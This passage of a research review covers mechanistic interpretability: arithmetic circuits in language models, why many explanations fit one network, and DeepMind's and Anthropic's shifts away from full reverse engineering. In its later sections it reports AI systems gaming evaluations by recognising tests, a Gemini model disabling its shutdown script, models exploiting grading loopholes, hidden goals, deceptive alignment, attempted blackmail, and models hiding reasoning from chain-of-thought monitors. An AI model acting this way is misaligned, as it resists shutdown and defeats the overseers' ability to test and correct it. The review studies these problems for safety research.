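To test the formula, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J with a different first number, replaced the activation at that number with the fitted helix for the original number, and measured how much the original answer's logit rose. At the best layer it rose by 7.21, about 86% of the 8.34 rise they got by inserting the real activation. A polynomial with the same number of terms reached only 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the formula's flexibility alone does not explain the result.

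In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the two helices to the last position. MLPs 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and MLPs 19 to 27 turn it into logits. When the researchers kept the most important 1% of neurons and set each of the others to its average value, the model could still complete 80% of the problems. When they replaced the real inputs of those important neurons with fitted waves, the model kept about 75% of that performance.

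Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the middle step, in which the MLPs turn two helices into one. They note that small networks use both Clock and Pizza for modular addition, and circles for the inputs and answer are compatible with either algorithm. The evidence is therefore stronger for the helix than for the Clock.

### Two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues traced how Haiku computes 36 + 59 and found two paths that run in parallel. One estimates the size of the answer, and the other works out its last digit. The second path relies on features that work like entries in a table. One of these features is active when the inputs end in 6 and 9, and it promotes answers that end in 5. Combined with an estimate in the nineties, this gives 95.

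The graph covers only this prompt, so the account has no overall percentage to set beside the other two.

### Do the three accounts conflict?

The choice of models can't explain the whole disagreement, because the first two groups both studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. They also largely agree that attention heads bring the numbers to the last position, where MLPs compute the answer. *All for One* (2025) likewise concludes that language models do mental arithmetic at the last token, using information from the other tokens.

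Some of the disagreement is about how to describe the same neurons. A neuron that fires when the sum is 5, 15, 25 and so on follows the rule "the sum ends in 5", and its activation is also a wave with period 10. A neuron that fires for sums in a certain range responds to one stretch of the line and of the circle with the longest period. Haiku's two paths divide the information in much the same way. Nikankin and colleagues themselves regard periodic features as one part of a more complex mechanism.

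The accounts differ on whether the model holds the sum at some intermediate stage. In the Clock account, the middle layers compute $a+b$ and later layers use it. In a pure bag of heuristics, each neuron responds to the numbers and directly raises the scores of certain answers, and the neurons act in no particular order.

The best evidence for such a stage comes from Kantamneni and Tegmark, who replaced the activation at the last position with a fitted helix that depended only on $a+b$. The right answer's logit still rose substantially. But an approximate sum would also raise that logit, along with those of neighbouring wrong answers. The helix might also be a by-product of heuristics, because once enough of them have contributed to the activation, it depends on the sum anyway.

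A sharper test would combine two problems in one run. The part of the activation that holds the sum would come from the first problem, and all the information about $a$ and $b$ available to the later layers would come from the second. The answer should match the first problem if the later layers read a stored sum, and the second if they apply heuristics to the original numbers.

The balance may vary between models. The helix for the sum had less effect in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models, and Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that the Clock could be one of several methods a model uses together. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that training also affects which representations a model develops. Models trained from scratch on sums too long for one token had to compute a sum modulo 1,000 for each output token, and they developed circular representations. When each number was a single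 token, several strategies worked, and the representations that emerged depended on the optimiser, the rule that updates the weights.

None of the three accounts includes a carry. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) treats this as a reason to doubt that the known addition circuits are unique and faithful, since carrying is essential to the algorithm. It also notes that probes have detected carry information in a model, but without evidence that the model uses it. Tests on the MIB benchmark did not find a convincing carry variable either.

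The objection is stronger for long numbers than for short ones. A model can add two small numbers by rotating around a circle of period 100, as on a clock, without carrying. A model that writes a sum in several tokens has to account for carries between them.

### Different algorithms for different inputs

A model may also use one procedure for some inputs and another for the rest. When no single hypothesis about partial sums fitted their fine-tuned GPT-2 Small, Pîslar and colleagues made this possibility testable by defining a combined algorithm, which divides the inputs into groups and assigns a different algorithm to each. For $x+y+z$, it might add $x$ and $y$ first when $x$ is at most 3, add $y$ and $z$ first when $x$ is between 4 and 6, and leave the intermediate steps unspecified when $x$ is larger.

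The researchers found such boundaries with a search rather than by hand. For every pair of the 1,000 possible inputs, they recorded whether interchange interventions between the two gave the result each algorithm predicts. They then looked for the largest group of inputs on which one algorithm reached a chosen accuracy, set that group aside, and repeated the search with the remaining inputs. They assigned any left over to the hypothesis with no intermediate steps.

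The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-2 Small to evaluate logical expressions such as "not (not X and Y)". A model could work out the bracket and then negate it, or move the negation inside first, which gives "X or not Y". There were only 64 possible inputs. In layer 10, single hypotheses perfectly explained at most half of them, while one combination of hypotheses explained 75% and another 88%. When the researchers accepted 80% accuracy instead of 100%, single hypotheses covered every input, so combining them made no difference.

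Accuracy within each group is high partly because the search puts an input in a group when the swaps work there, so the percentages make the results look stronger than they are. The evidence would be more convincing if researchers could state a rule for the groups in advance and confirm it on new inputs. A full explanation would also have to cover how the model selects a procedure.

### Counting every explanation of a small network

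Better experiments might resolve the disagreement about addition. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the usual tests would single out one explanation even if researchers could try every candidate. They used networks small enough to search exhaustively.

The main example is a network that computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each. One algorithm for XOR checks whether at least one input is true and whether both are, and returns true if the first condition holds but the second doesn't. Another checks whether only the first input is true and whether only the second is, and returns true if either condition holds. The two algorithms use different intermediate variables, so they are different explanations of what happens inside the network.

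The researchers first worked from circuits to algorithms. They removed every possible set of neurons and connections and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to label the neurons in each circuit as logic gates that matched their activations. They found about 536 labellings per circuit on average, or 45,543 explanations in total.

They then started with algorithms and looked for ways to align them with the model. They tested two of the 56 suitable formulas for XOR. Both had alignments with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, 159 in total.

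In further networks trained on various logic gates, the number of explanations grew quickly with size:

| Search | Median number of explanations, 2 neurons per hidden layer | Median, 5 neurons per hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| From circuits to algorithms | 38 | 910,000 |
| From algorithms to circuits | 8 | 3,700 |

These medians leave out networks with no valid explanation. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one alignment, and none had exactly one labelled circuit.

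Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they differ only in where they place the same algorithm in the network, so the counts do not show that thousands of different algorithms fit. XOR also has only four combinations of inputs, which leaves few cases where an intermediate variable could fail to match a neuron. Networks trained on several gates at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four gates, which suggests that computing more gates constrains the explanations more.

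Size alone does not seem to solve the problem. Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers, which were small enough to search. These networks were not Transformers, and nobody has shown that the same holds for a language model. But the researchers reasonably argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why.

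### When the map does the work

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a more general result about causal abstraction. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses a linear map from activations to an algorithm's variables, but the formal definition allows any reversible one. The theorem states that with no limit on the map, any algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with any network, under five assumptions:

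- **Countable inputs.** One could list all the possible inputs, as with texts of finite length.
- **No lost information.** At every layer, different inputs produce different activations.
- **Reachable outputs.** At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- **Matching order.** The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the order in which the algorithm computes them.
- **A successful network.** The network solves the task.

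The second assumption matters most. If an activation identifies the whole input, a complicated enough map can look up the value that any variable would have for that input. After a swap, the algorithm predicts a certain output. By the third assumption, some activation produces that output, so the map can be built to return that activation. The map then works like a table of correct answers, and the perfect score provides almost no information about the network.

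The proof shows only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues tried to learn one. They used Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters and the indirect object identification task. The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the first or second name is repeated. For the map, they trained a reversible neural network with up to eight layers.

Interchange intervention accuracy reached nearly 100% even in Pythia models with random weights, which cannot do the task. The theorem does not cover these models because they violate its last assumption. During training, the 410-million-parameter model began to do the task at around step 3,000, but the eight-layer map fitted it almost perfectly from the start. The fit of a linear map roughly tracked the model's improvement and was nearly perfect only at the end.

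On the task of comparing two pairs of objects, no kind of learned map succeeded for an algorithm that stores the first object's identity. All stayed at about 50%, probably because even the largest map was too small. The theorem therefore does not limit how hard a misleading map may be to learn.

### Misleading subspaces

Linear maps can also mislead. In 2023, Makelov and colleagues described an "interpretability illusion", in which a swap produces the predicted change in output, but does so by activating a dormant pathway that the model does not normally use for the task.

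Suppose a network copies its input $x$ to two neurons, leaves a third at zero, and computes its output from all three:

$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad \text{output} = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3.$$

The output is always $x$ and comes entirely from the third neuron. The first neuron holds $x$ but affects nothing, and the second could affect the output but is always zero.

If the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, replacing the base's component along the direction (1, 1, 0) with the source's changes the base activations from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. We would expect this output if the direction held $x$, but the direction does not involve the neuron that the network uses. The first neuron's activation differs between the two inputs, and the swap transfers part of that difference to the second neuron, which affects the output.

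In this example, replacing both of the first two neurons with their values from the source reveals the problem. The result is (5, 0, 1), and the output stays at 1. The pair as a whole therefore does not control the answer, even though a single direction within it appeared to.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who developed DAS, replied in 2024. According to Méloux and colleagues, the reply argued in part that the explanations still allow researchers to predict and control the model's behaviour. This argument works if the goal is control, because researchers can change an output through a dormant pathway as well as an active one. But it does little to establish which algorithm the model runs on ordinary inputs, because the dormant pathway does nothing on those inputs.

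Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's activations layer by layer. They argue that the ideal explanatorily faithful explanation is unique. Even if it is, the results above mean that researchers can't assume an explanation is the ideal one just because it passes the usual tests.

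### Restricting the map and preferring simplicity

The most direct solution to the problem the theorem raises is to allow only linear maps. These can still handle some curved representations. The helix, for example, is curved but lies in a nine-dimensional subspace, so a linear method can swap a number's entire representation without modeling the curve.

But a linear map is only justified if the model stores the variable linearly, and the swap is meant to help show how the model stores it. Sutter and colleagues say they find linear maps more convincing in the Pythia experiment but cannot formally justify that intuition. A linear map sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so it may also learn part of the task. A linear map can also find the dormant pathway in the three-neuron example, because that pathway needs only one direction.

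Researchers could instead choose the simplest explanation that fits. Méloux and colleagues found that this did not single out one explanation in their networks, and they question whether one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different account. Simplicity is a more useful criterion if it also covers the map from activations to the algorithm's variables. A one-variable algorithm looks very simple, but if the map requires an eight-layer neural network, most of the explanation is in the map.

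Researchers have not agreed on how to weigh a map's complexity against its accuracy. They had the same problem with probes, where a powerful classifier can learn to compute a variable the model never computed. They proposed several measures of complexity but never settled the debate, according to Sutter and colleagues.

### New inputs and several kinds of evidence

Testing on new inputs is better at catching maps that memorise. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, their flexible map failed on the new names. The misleading maps did generalise to new sentences with familiar names, so ordinary held-out examples are not always enough. Any claim based on a learned map should have to pass a test on inputs that are new in the way those names were.

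New inputs can't distinguish between algorithms whose predictions match on every input researchers can test. Méloux and colleagues, for example, had already tested all four possible inputs to XOR. In larger tasks, the most useful inputs are those for which two proposed algorithms predict different results, such as the sums a model gets wrong.

Different kinds of evidence can also expose an attractive but false account. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained small Transformers to find one digit of a number written in another base. Given a number $N$, a base $B$ and a digit position $D$, the answer is

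$$\left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B.$$

For $N = 255$, $B = 16$ and $D = 1$, dividing 255 by 16 and rounding down gives 15, and the remainder when 15 is divided by 16 is also 15. The formula suggests an algorithm that computes $B^D$, divides $N$ by it, rounds down, and takes the remainder after dividing by $B$.

The models got 99.83% of new combinations of number and base right. Linear probes at the position of $D$ could read $B^D$ almost perfectly and explained 96% of the variance in the quotient, $N/B^D$. Probes could also read these values fairly well from untrained networks, which weakens this evidence that the models follow the formula.

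Darade and Thorat then tested what the model passes from that position to the positions where it writes the answer. They replaced this information with information from a run in which only one of the three inputs was different:

| Input that differed | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|
| $N$ | unchanged in 100% of cases |
| $B$ | unchanged in 100% of cases |
| $D$ | matched the other run in 99.84% of cases |

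If the model sent the quotient along this route, changing $N$ or $B$ should have changed the answer, but the route carries only $D$. A separate search found a circuit that kept about a fifth of the attention connections and was still right 93.4% of the time. In that circuit, the three inputs mostly travel separately to the output positions and are combined there.

Here the patching rules out the most obvious version of the algorithm, and the circuit search makes it unlikely that the model computes the quotient anywhere else before the output positions. Neither method shows how the model combines the inputs once they reach those positions. Several kinds of evidence can narrow the candidates without leaving an algorithm that researchers can write down.

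### Comparing models without naming the algorithm

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose the easier problem of finding out whether two models run the same algorithm without identifying that algorithm. They call two explanations equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. If a small model and a large one turn out to have equivalent explanations, researchers could study the small one and apply its explanation to both.

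It is impossible to check every such model, so their method samples some:

1. Find the parts of each model that do not matter for the task.
2. Alter those parts at random to make variants that should still run the same algorithm.
3. Measure how well a linear map can translate the activations of one model into those of another.
4. Check whether a model is closer to its own variant than to the other model.

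If the two models run the same algorithm, the model's own variant should be closer only about half the time, but if they run different algorithms, it should almost always be closer. The researchers turn the result into a score called congruity, which is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second.

They first tested this on Transformers whose algorithms they already knew. They wrote six RASP programs that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 Transformers for each program. Congruity was high between Transformers that ran the same program. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs. The score therefore seems to reflect partial similarity as well as exact matches.

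Earlier research had found one circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models. Average congruity was 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two. Pythia-160M came out as equivalent to Pythia-2.8B, which is more than 15 times larger.

This second test is less decisive because GPT-2 and Pythia models also differ in architecture and training data, which could make their activations different even if they ran the same algorithm. The method also requires finding a circuit first, to know which parts are safe to alter, and Méloux and colleagues found that a network can have many valid circuits.

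Sun and Toneva also compared GPT-2's ordinary text prediction with its ability to name parts of speech. Congruity was 0.48 across all tokens and higher for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation, which depend more on grammar. Researchers could use a score like this to find parts of a complicated behaviour that resemble a simpler one, but they would still have to work out the algorithm for the simpler one.

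## What the research programme tries to establish, and the dispute over pursuing it

Sun and Toneva's method can suggest that two models run the same algorithm without revealing what the algorithm is. Most claims in mechanistic interpretability are similarly limited. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, set a much higher bar for understanding a network, which is being able to predict its behaviour even on arbitrary inputs. A single study usually tries to establish one of the following, listed roughly from weakest to strongest:

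| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| These steps produce the behaviour on these inputs | Changing an intermediate variable changes the output as the algorithm predicts |
| The same steps produce it on new kinds of input | Correct predictions about inputs unlike those used to find the steps |
| Nothing else in the model contributes | The behaviour survives when researchers replace everything outside the explanation, in any combination |
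| Other models use the same steps | The same experiments on models with different starting weights, sizes and training data |
| The model does not run some other procedure, such as hidden planning towards a goal | A search that would have found the procedure anywhere in the model, on any input |

Lindsey and colleagues needed only a few prompts to establish that Claude 3.5 Haiku has a step that finds a state's capital. The claim that Haiku uses this step for capitals in general requires tests with other wordings, languages and countries.

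The best tests on new inputs start with a prediction that would be surprising if the explanation were wrong. Gao and colleagues made one when they worked out from a circuit that long nested lists would make a model close too few brackets. testingthewaters suggests a minimum standard, which is that an explanation should tell a researcher more about what the model will do than reading the prompt would. The post also lists kinds of text that might break explanations based on ordinary documents:

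- patterns that the model has to learn within the prompt
- strings of random words
- rare tokens that make models behave strangely
- system prompts and other texts that developers emphasise in training
- jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training

Researchers might also be able to explain a model on every small region of its data and still have no explanation that covers all the regions. A mathematician raised this possibility in a comment on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a 2025 essay by Leo Gao of OpenAI. Pîslar and colleagues' model for adding three numbers may be a small example, since no single hypothesis about partial sums fitted all its inputs. Researchers with only local explanations would still need to know which one applies to a new prompt.

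Researchers have to test the rest of the model as well as the circuit to show that nothing outside the circuit contributes. The circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) passed the easier tests of this kind and failed the hardest. An effect that is small on average can also be large on a few inputs.

Whether an explanation holds in other models is a separate question, because two models can share a step even if both also do something else. Induction heads are widespread, but the IOI circuit seems to differ between GPT-2 and Pythia models. Companies replace their models often, so an explanation that holds for only one set of weights is soon out of date.

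### Why absence is hardest to show

One good experiment can show that a model plans ahead, but researchers have to check every part of the model on every input to show that it never does. When Lindsey and colleagues found no planned rhyme in a poem, for example, they could not rule out that their transcoder had failed to capture one.

A commenter on Gao's essay pointed out that the same problem affects ordinary questions about a model, because answering one with certainty requires arguing that no hidden structure anywhere in the model would invalidate the answer. The commenter had once hoped that good heuristic arguments would be enough, but became less optimistic because of self-repair and attention heads that suppress the right answer.

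Testing behaviour alone runs into the same difficulty. If a model passes a million randomly chosen tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about three in a million, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a billion similar uses would produce about 3,000 failures. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model behaves the same way in both.

Researchers can make a negative result more informative by checking whether their search finds a procedure they know is there. In an experiment by Marks and colleagues, one group of researchers fine-tuned a model to have a hidden goal, and others tried to discover the goal without knowing what it was. Suppose that a method finds 80% of such planted goals and never raises a false alarm, and that researchers initially think there is a 10% chance that a new model has a hidden goal. If the method finds nothing, the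 chance falls to

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.2}{0.1 \times 0.2 + 0.9} \approx 2\%.$$

This is useful evidence, but its value depends on whether the 80% figure for planted goals also holds for hidden goals that arise in ordinary training. Nobody can measure that directly without a collection of such goals to test on.

Narrower claims of absence are much easier to establish. Darade and Thorat, for example, could rule out that one route in their models carried two of the three inputs. Researchers can also use the architecture to rule out a procedure that needs more successive steps than the model has layers, at least within one forward pass. It is harder to show that a model has no hidden goal, because that claim doesn't specify where to look or what form the goal would take.

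### The safety argument

The main safety argument for reverse engineering is that good behaviour in tests can have more than one internal cause. Imagine two models that receive harmful requests:

| Procedure | Request in an obvious test | Same request in real use |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse if the request is harmful | refuses | refuses |
| Refuse if the request is harmful and this looks like a test | refuses | complies |

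Obvious tests cannot distinguish a model that refuses consistently from one that refuses only when it recognises a test, however many are run. More realistic tests might, but a capable model may recognise those too. If researchers could find the model's internal variable for "this looks like a test" and show that the refusal depends on it, they would know the difference before deployment. Barez and colleagues similarly argue that standard behavioural safety measures are not robust to deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training in order to pursue a different goal later.

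When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before the model's release in 2025, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly dropped to 0%. Nanda, Engels and colleagues explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. When Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a direction in the model's activations that represents being evaluated, the model misbehaved in about 8% of cases.

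The result is good evidence that the 0% was misleading, but the 8% is less certain. Subtracting a direction can have side effects, and Nanda, Engels and colleagues say that ruling these out is a core difficulty. They also report that subtracting several other directions stopped Sonnet 4.5 from mentioning that it was in a test but did not make it more likely to attempt blackmail. The measured rate therefore depends on which direction researchers subtract.

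Looking inside a model gives researchers more ways to tell apart rival causes of its behaviour, but it doesn't fully solve the problem, because several algorithms can fit the same activations.

### Can a partial explanation support a guarantee?

One objection is that harmful behaviour could come from the part of the model that nobody has explained. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, accepts this. He told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that full understanding "hasn't really panned out" and that he saw no realistic way to understand enough to give the robust guarantees some people want. Wiblin summarised Nanda's view by saying that the most ambitious version of the field is probably dead.

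Work on tiny models supports the objection. Gross and colleagues' shorter proofs guaranteed less accuracy than their networks achieved, because the explanations were incomplete. An explanation of a language model would leave out far more.

The objection matters less if researchers use partial explanations to find problems. If they discover that a model has a hidden goal, its developer can delay the release without knowing how the rest of the model works. A partial explanation can also suggest which inputs to test or what to change in training. It is much weaker evidence that a model is safe, and a convincing but incomplete explanation could make people less careful. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding as one of the field's risks.

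The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is developing mechanistic estimates, which fall between a guarantee and a test. Hilton describes ARC's conjecture that such an estimate can always match random sampling, given suitable advice about the model. Such estimates would be most valuable for rare failures. If a failure happens once in a billion inputs, a million samples will almost certainly miss it, but an estimate based on the model's structure might not.

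ARC is far from achieving this for large networks. It would consider matching random sampling on its 432-parameter network a major breakthrough, and commercial language models have billions of parameters.

### DeepMind's change of direction

On 1 December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced that their team had given up complete reverse engineering as its main goal. They now choose a problem that matters for the safety of artificial general intelligence, find a measurable "proxy task" for it, and try the simplest methods first. They use methods from outside mechanistic interpretability whenever those work.

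One reason was that models had changed. Newer models show behaviour that earlier ones did not, such as recognising when they are being tested and exploiting loopholes in how they are graded, so researchers can study some safety problems directly. These models also work for long periods, use tools and write out long chains of thought, and most existing techniques work poorly on such behaviour.

The team was also disappointed with progress, both its own and that of others. It listed several obstacles to reverse engineering:

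- Superposition can spread features over several layers.
- Self-repair makes it hard to get clean results from removing components.
- Methods that break activations into features leave large errors, which show no sign of going away.
- Models designed to be interpretable show no sign of becoming cheap enough to compete with leading ones.

The best evidence comes from the team's own work on sparse autoencoders, which it studied for much of 2024. The team judged them mainly by how accurately they reconstructed activations with few features. These scores improved, but the researchers could not say what a given error meant for the questions they cared about. They learned more from specific tasks. They had predicted that a classifier built from a few interpretable features would handle unfamiliar data better, but this turned out to be mostly false. Sparse autoencoders also did poorly at removing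 knowledge from models, but they were useful for finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as features that represent whether a model knows facts about a person or place.

In the Sonnet 4.5 case, sparse autoencoders did no better than a direction calculated from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Lindsey's team had a very incomplete understanding of the model, but could still correct a misleading test.

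Sometimes the DeepMind researchers did not need to look inside the model. They placed Gemini 2.5 Pro in a computer environment where it had to solve mathematical problems and would be shut down before finishing them. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when asked to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its chain of thought and concluded that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority over everything else, it always complied. The researchers say they no longer think that methods that look inside a model are inherently more rigorous.

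These cases show that partial understanding and simple methods can solve real problems. They provide less evidence about a model that deliberately conceals its reasons, since Gemini wrote its reasons down. The DeepMind team calls ambitious work "one bet among several" and argues that an additional researcher would probably do more good by working on safety tasks with modern models. It doesn't claim that ambitious work is useless or should stop.

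### The case for full understanding

Gao, first author of the work on weight-sparse models, published a reply within days that gives two reasons for trying to understand networks fully.

Gao's first argument is that seeing the mechanism makes it easier to tell rival explanations apart. He compares other methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, where each experiment gives a little information and the overall picture can be misleading. A programmer who switches to a debugger, which can inspect the whole program as it runs, often finds several wrong assumptions at once. Gao thinks this matters most when competing hypotheses predict the same behaviour, as with a scheming model.

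His second reason is that future AI systems will probably be very different from current ones. Someone who understands why a safety method works has a better chance of predicting which changes will break it.

Gao also points to progress. The IOI circuit has many attention heads, each with 64 channels, while his team needed only around half a dozen channels and neurons to explain behaviours he considers about as complex. The comparison favours the newer work, because his team trained models to have simple circuits, while Wang and colleagues studied an existing model. Gao acknowledges this difference, but expects researchers to be able to extend the methods to existing models.

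He proposes to work upwards from small models. Researchers would learn how to make GPT-2 interpretable by first making GPT-1 interpretable, even if the original method never worked on the largest models. This plan depends on small and large models having enough in common. It also takes time, which is a large part of the disagreement. The DeepMind team wants results within about ten years and gives special weight to the possibility that artificial general intelligence will arrive in two to five years.

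Hilton criticises ambitious researchers for a different reason. He thinks they have put too much effort into partly understanding extremely complex models and too little into fully understanding slightly complex ones. People probably need to find models with a few hundred parameters easy to understand before they can understand one with billions.

A commenter on Gao's essay argued that when developers train a model to remove an internal sign of bad behaviour, they also reward it for hiding the sign. The commenter expects deeper understanding to help because it would let developers correct the cause of the problem and may be harder to evade. Neither advantage has been shown in a commercial model, but the possibility that a model might learn to hide such signs is a reason not to rely on a single detector.

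### Two ways to measure progress

The two sides disagree about what would count as evidence that their work is succeeding. The DeepMind researchers want to judge reverse engineering as they judge everything else, by whether it helps with a task. Gao prefers to test explanations directly, with methods such as replacing a model's activations with those predicted from written descriptions of its features, or applying causal scrubbing to a circuit. In these tests, a good explanation should leave the model's performance intact.

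Gao says that every current method scores zero on the strongest such tests the field can devise. He sees this as an advantage, because the field has plenty of room to improve before it runs out of tests. But when every method scores zero, researchers can't tell which is closest to working, so they use weaker tests in the meantime. He adds that they have little incentive to choose stricter tests, since a more rigorous paper's results may look no more impressive than earlier ones.

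Judging interpretability research by its performance on tasks has its own weaknesses. The DeepMind team warns that a lie detector could do very well on a benchmark by catching models that write "I should lie now", and still miss real deception. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that interpretability methods then have to compete with methods that need fewer resources and never look inside the model. It argues that researchers would, over time, keep whatever performs best on the task and drop work that mainly produces understanding.

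The two measures are easier to reconcile if the task itself requires an explanation. Examples include finding a hidden goal and predicting a small change to a prompt that will stop a model from deceiving. The DeepMind team accepts any falsifiable prediction of this kind as a proxy task, provided the phenomenon matters for safety. Gao and colleagues' prediction about nested lists would count as a test of understanding, though perhaps not as a safety problem.

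The researchers at DeepMind also doubt the value of studying tiny models, including GPT-2 Small, because their quirks may not carry over to leading models. They accept that good projects on such models are possible, but ask for a stronger justification. Discouraging this work is a serious drawback of the pragmatic approach, since much of what researchers know about complete algorithms comes from models of this size or smaller. For the same reason, the warning that findings may not carry over is a fair one about the existing evidence.

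### Anthropic's new priorities

On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team had mainly pursued a long-term effort to understand models fully by splitting them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the past year, it had moved substantially towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It had also begun to study what he calls model cognition at other levels of abstraction.

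Lindsey gives two reasons that DeepMind had not emphasised a year earlier. One is that reading a model's written reasoning may become a less reliable way to catch problems. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. This weakens the method that worked so well for Gemini's resistance to shutdown and makes tools that inspect activations more urgent, including simple ones that do not recover an algorithm.

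The other reason is that AI systems have caused real incidents, including cyberattacks on people and systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators often want to know what a model was representing when it acted, or which part of the context led to its decision. They usually need an answer about one event quickly, and a complete account of the model would take much longer.

A team that had pursued full understanding for years has changed its priorities, which is evidence that its members now see better uses for their time. It is weaker evidence that full understanding is impossible, since urgent problems would be a reason to change priorities even if the long-term work were going well. The team's new aims still include basic science, such as studying how models generalise from their training.

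The announcement came only weeks after Cammarata and others at Goodfire argued that individual neurons are much easier to understand than most researchers had believed. If they are right, one obstacle on DeepMind's 2025 list is smaller than it seemed, but others would remain, such as self-repair and computations that run over thousands of tokens.

### Scepticism about the whole programme

Some critics think the ambitious version was a mistake from the start. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that years of effort have produced little insight into how AI systems behave. They doubt that anyone can reduce systems this complex to mechanisms simple enough for a person to understand, and recommend starting from high-level representations instead. In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Hendrycks called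 DeepMind's change of direction "entirely foreseeable" and said this was why he had left interpretability out of an earlier list of unsolved safety problems.

One of Gao's commenters expands on the point about complexity, arguing that a language model absorbs more details about the world than any human mind can hold. Looking only at the details relevant to one question works well for explaining why a model gave a certain answer, but less well for ruling something out, because a person first has to know that the remaining details are irrelevant.

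*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* defends the field against the claim that interpretability has contributed nothing major to AI. It credits the discovery of induction heads with leading to better state space models (networks that process text without standard attention), and causal abstraction with leading to better ways to steer language models. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus took a method for seeing what an image classifier responds to and used it to improve the classifier to the best performance of its time.

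These examples answer the complaint that interpretability is useless, but not Hendrycks and Hiscott's main argument, because none of them required a complete account of a large model. The induction head comes closest, because it is a small algorithm that researchers could describe step by step and then use in a new design.

Another commenter on the DeepMind post objected to the pragmatic approach of choosing research by its expected impact within ten years. The commenter argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of their theories, and that researchers who demand a practical case in advance will tend to miss the most important discoveries. Others replied that most progress is incremental and that many small reductions in risk can add up to a large one. Famous breakthroughs are a selective sample, since few people remember the curious researchers who found nothing. But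 the DeepMind team's account of Lindsey's group gives the critic some support. The group often explored a model for weeks without a defined task, and found objective tasks most useful for checking a result at the end.

### What researchers count as unsolved

Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering into three steps: splitting the network into parts, proposing what each part does, and testing the proposal. Researchers still disagree about all three steps, including whether to split the network into neurons, learned features or pieces of the weights.

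Nearly two years later, Barez and colleagues still list incomplete explanations, scale, generalisation to new inputs, robustness to attacks and the lack of agreed ways to evaluate results as open problems. They also ask whether an interpretation describes something true about a model or is only a convenient way to talk about it, and whether current findings will transfer to systems that are not Transformers. They treat the ambitious and pragmatic approaches as two of six. The other four are studying how mechanisms develop in training, tracing the causes of behaviour over time, having models interpret themselves, and automating the research.

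Their list begins with the question of when mechanistic understanding is necessary. The answer differs between the two best-known cases from the 2025 debate. Researchers explained why Gemini resisted being shut down just by reading its reasoning and editing the prompt. But they had to change Sonnet 4.5's activations to find out how it would behave if it did not suspect a test. No one recovered the algorithm the model was running in either case.
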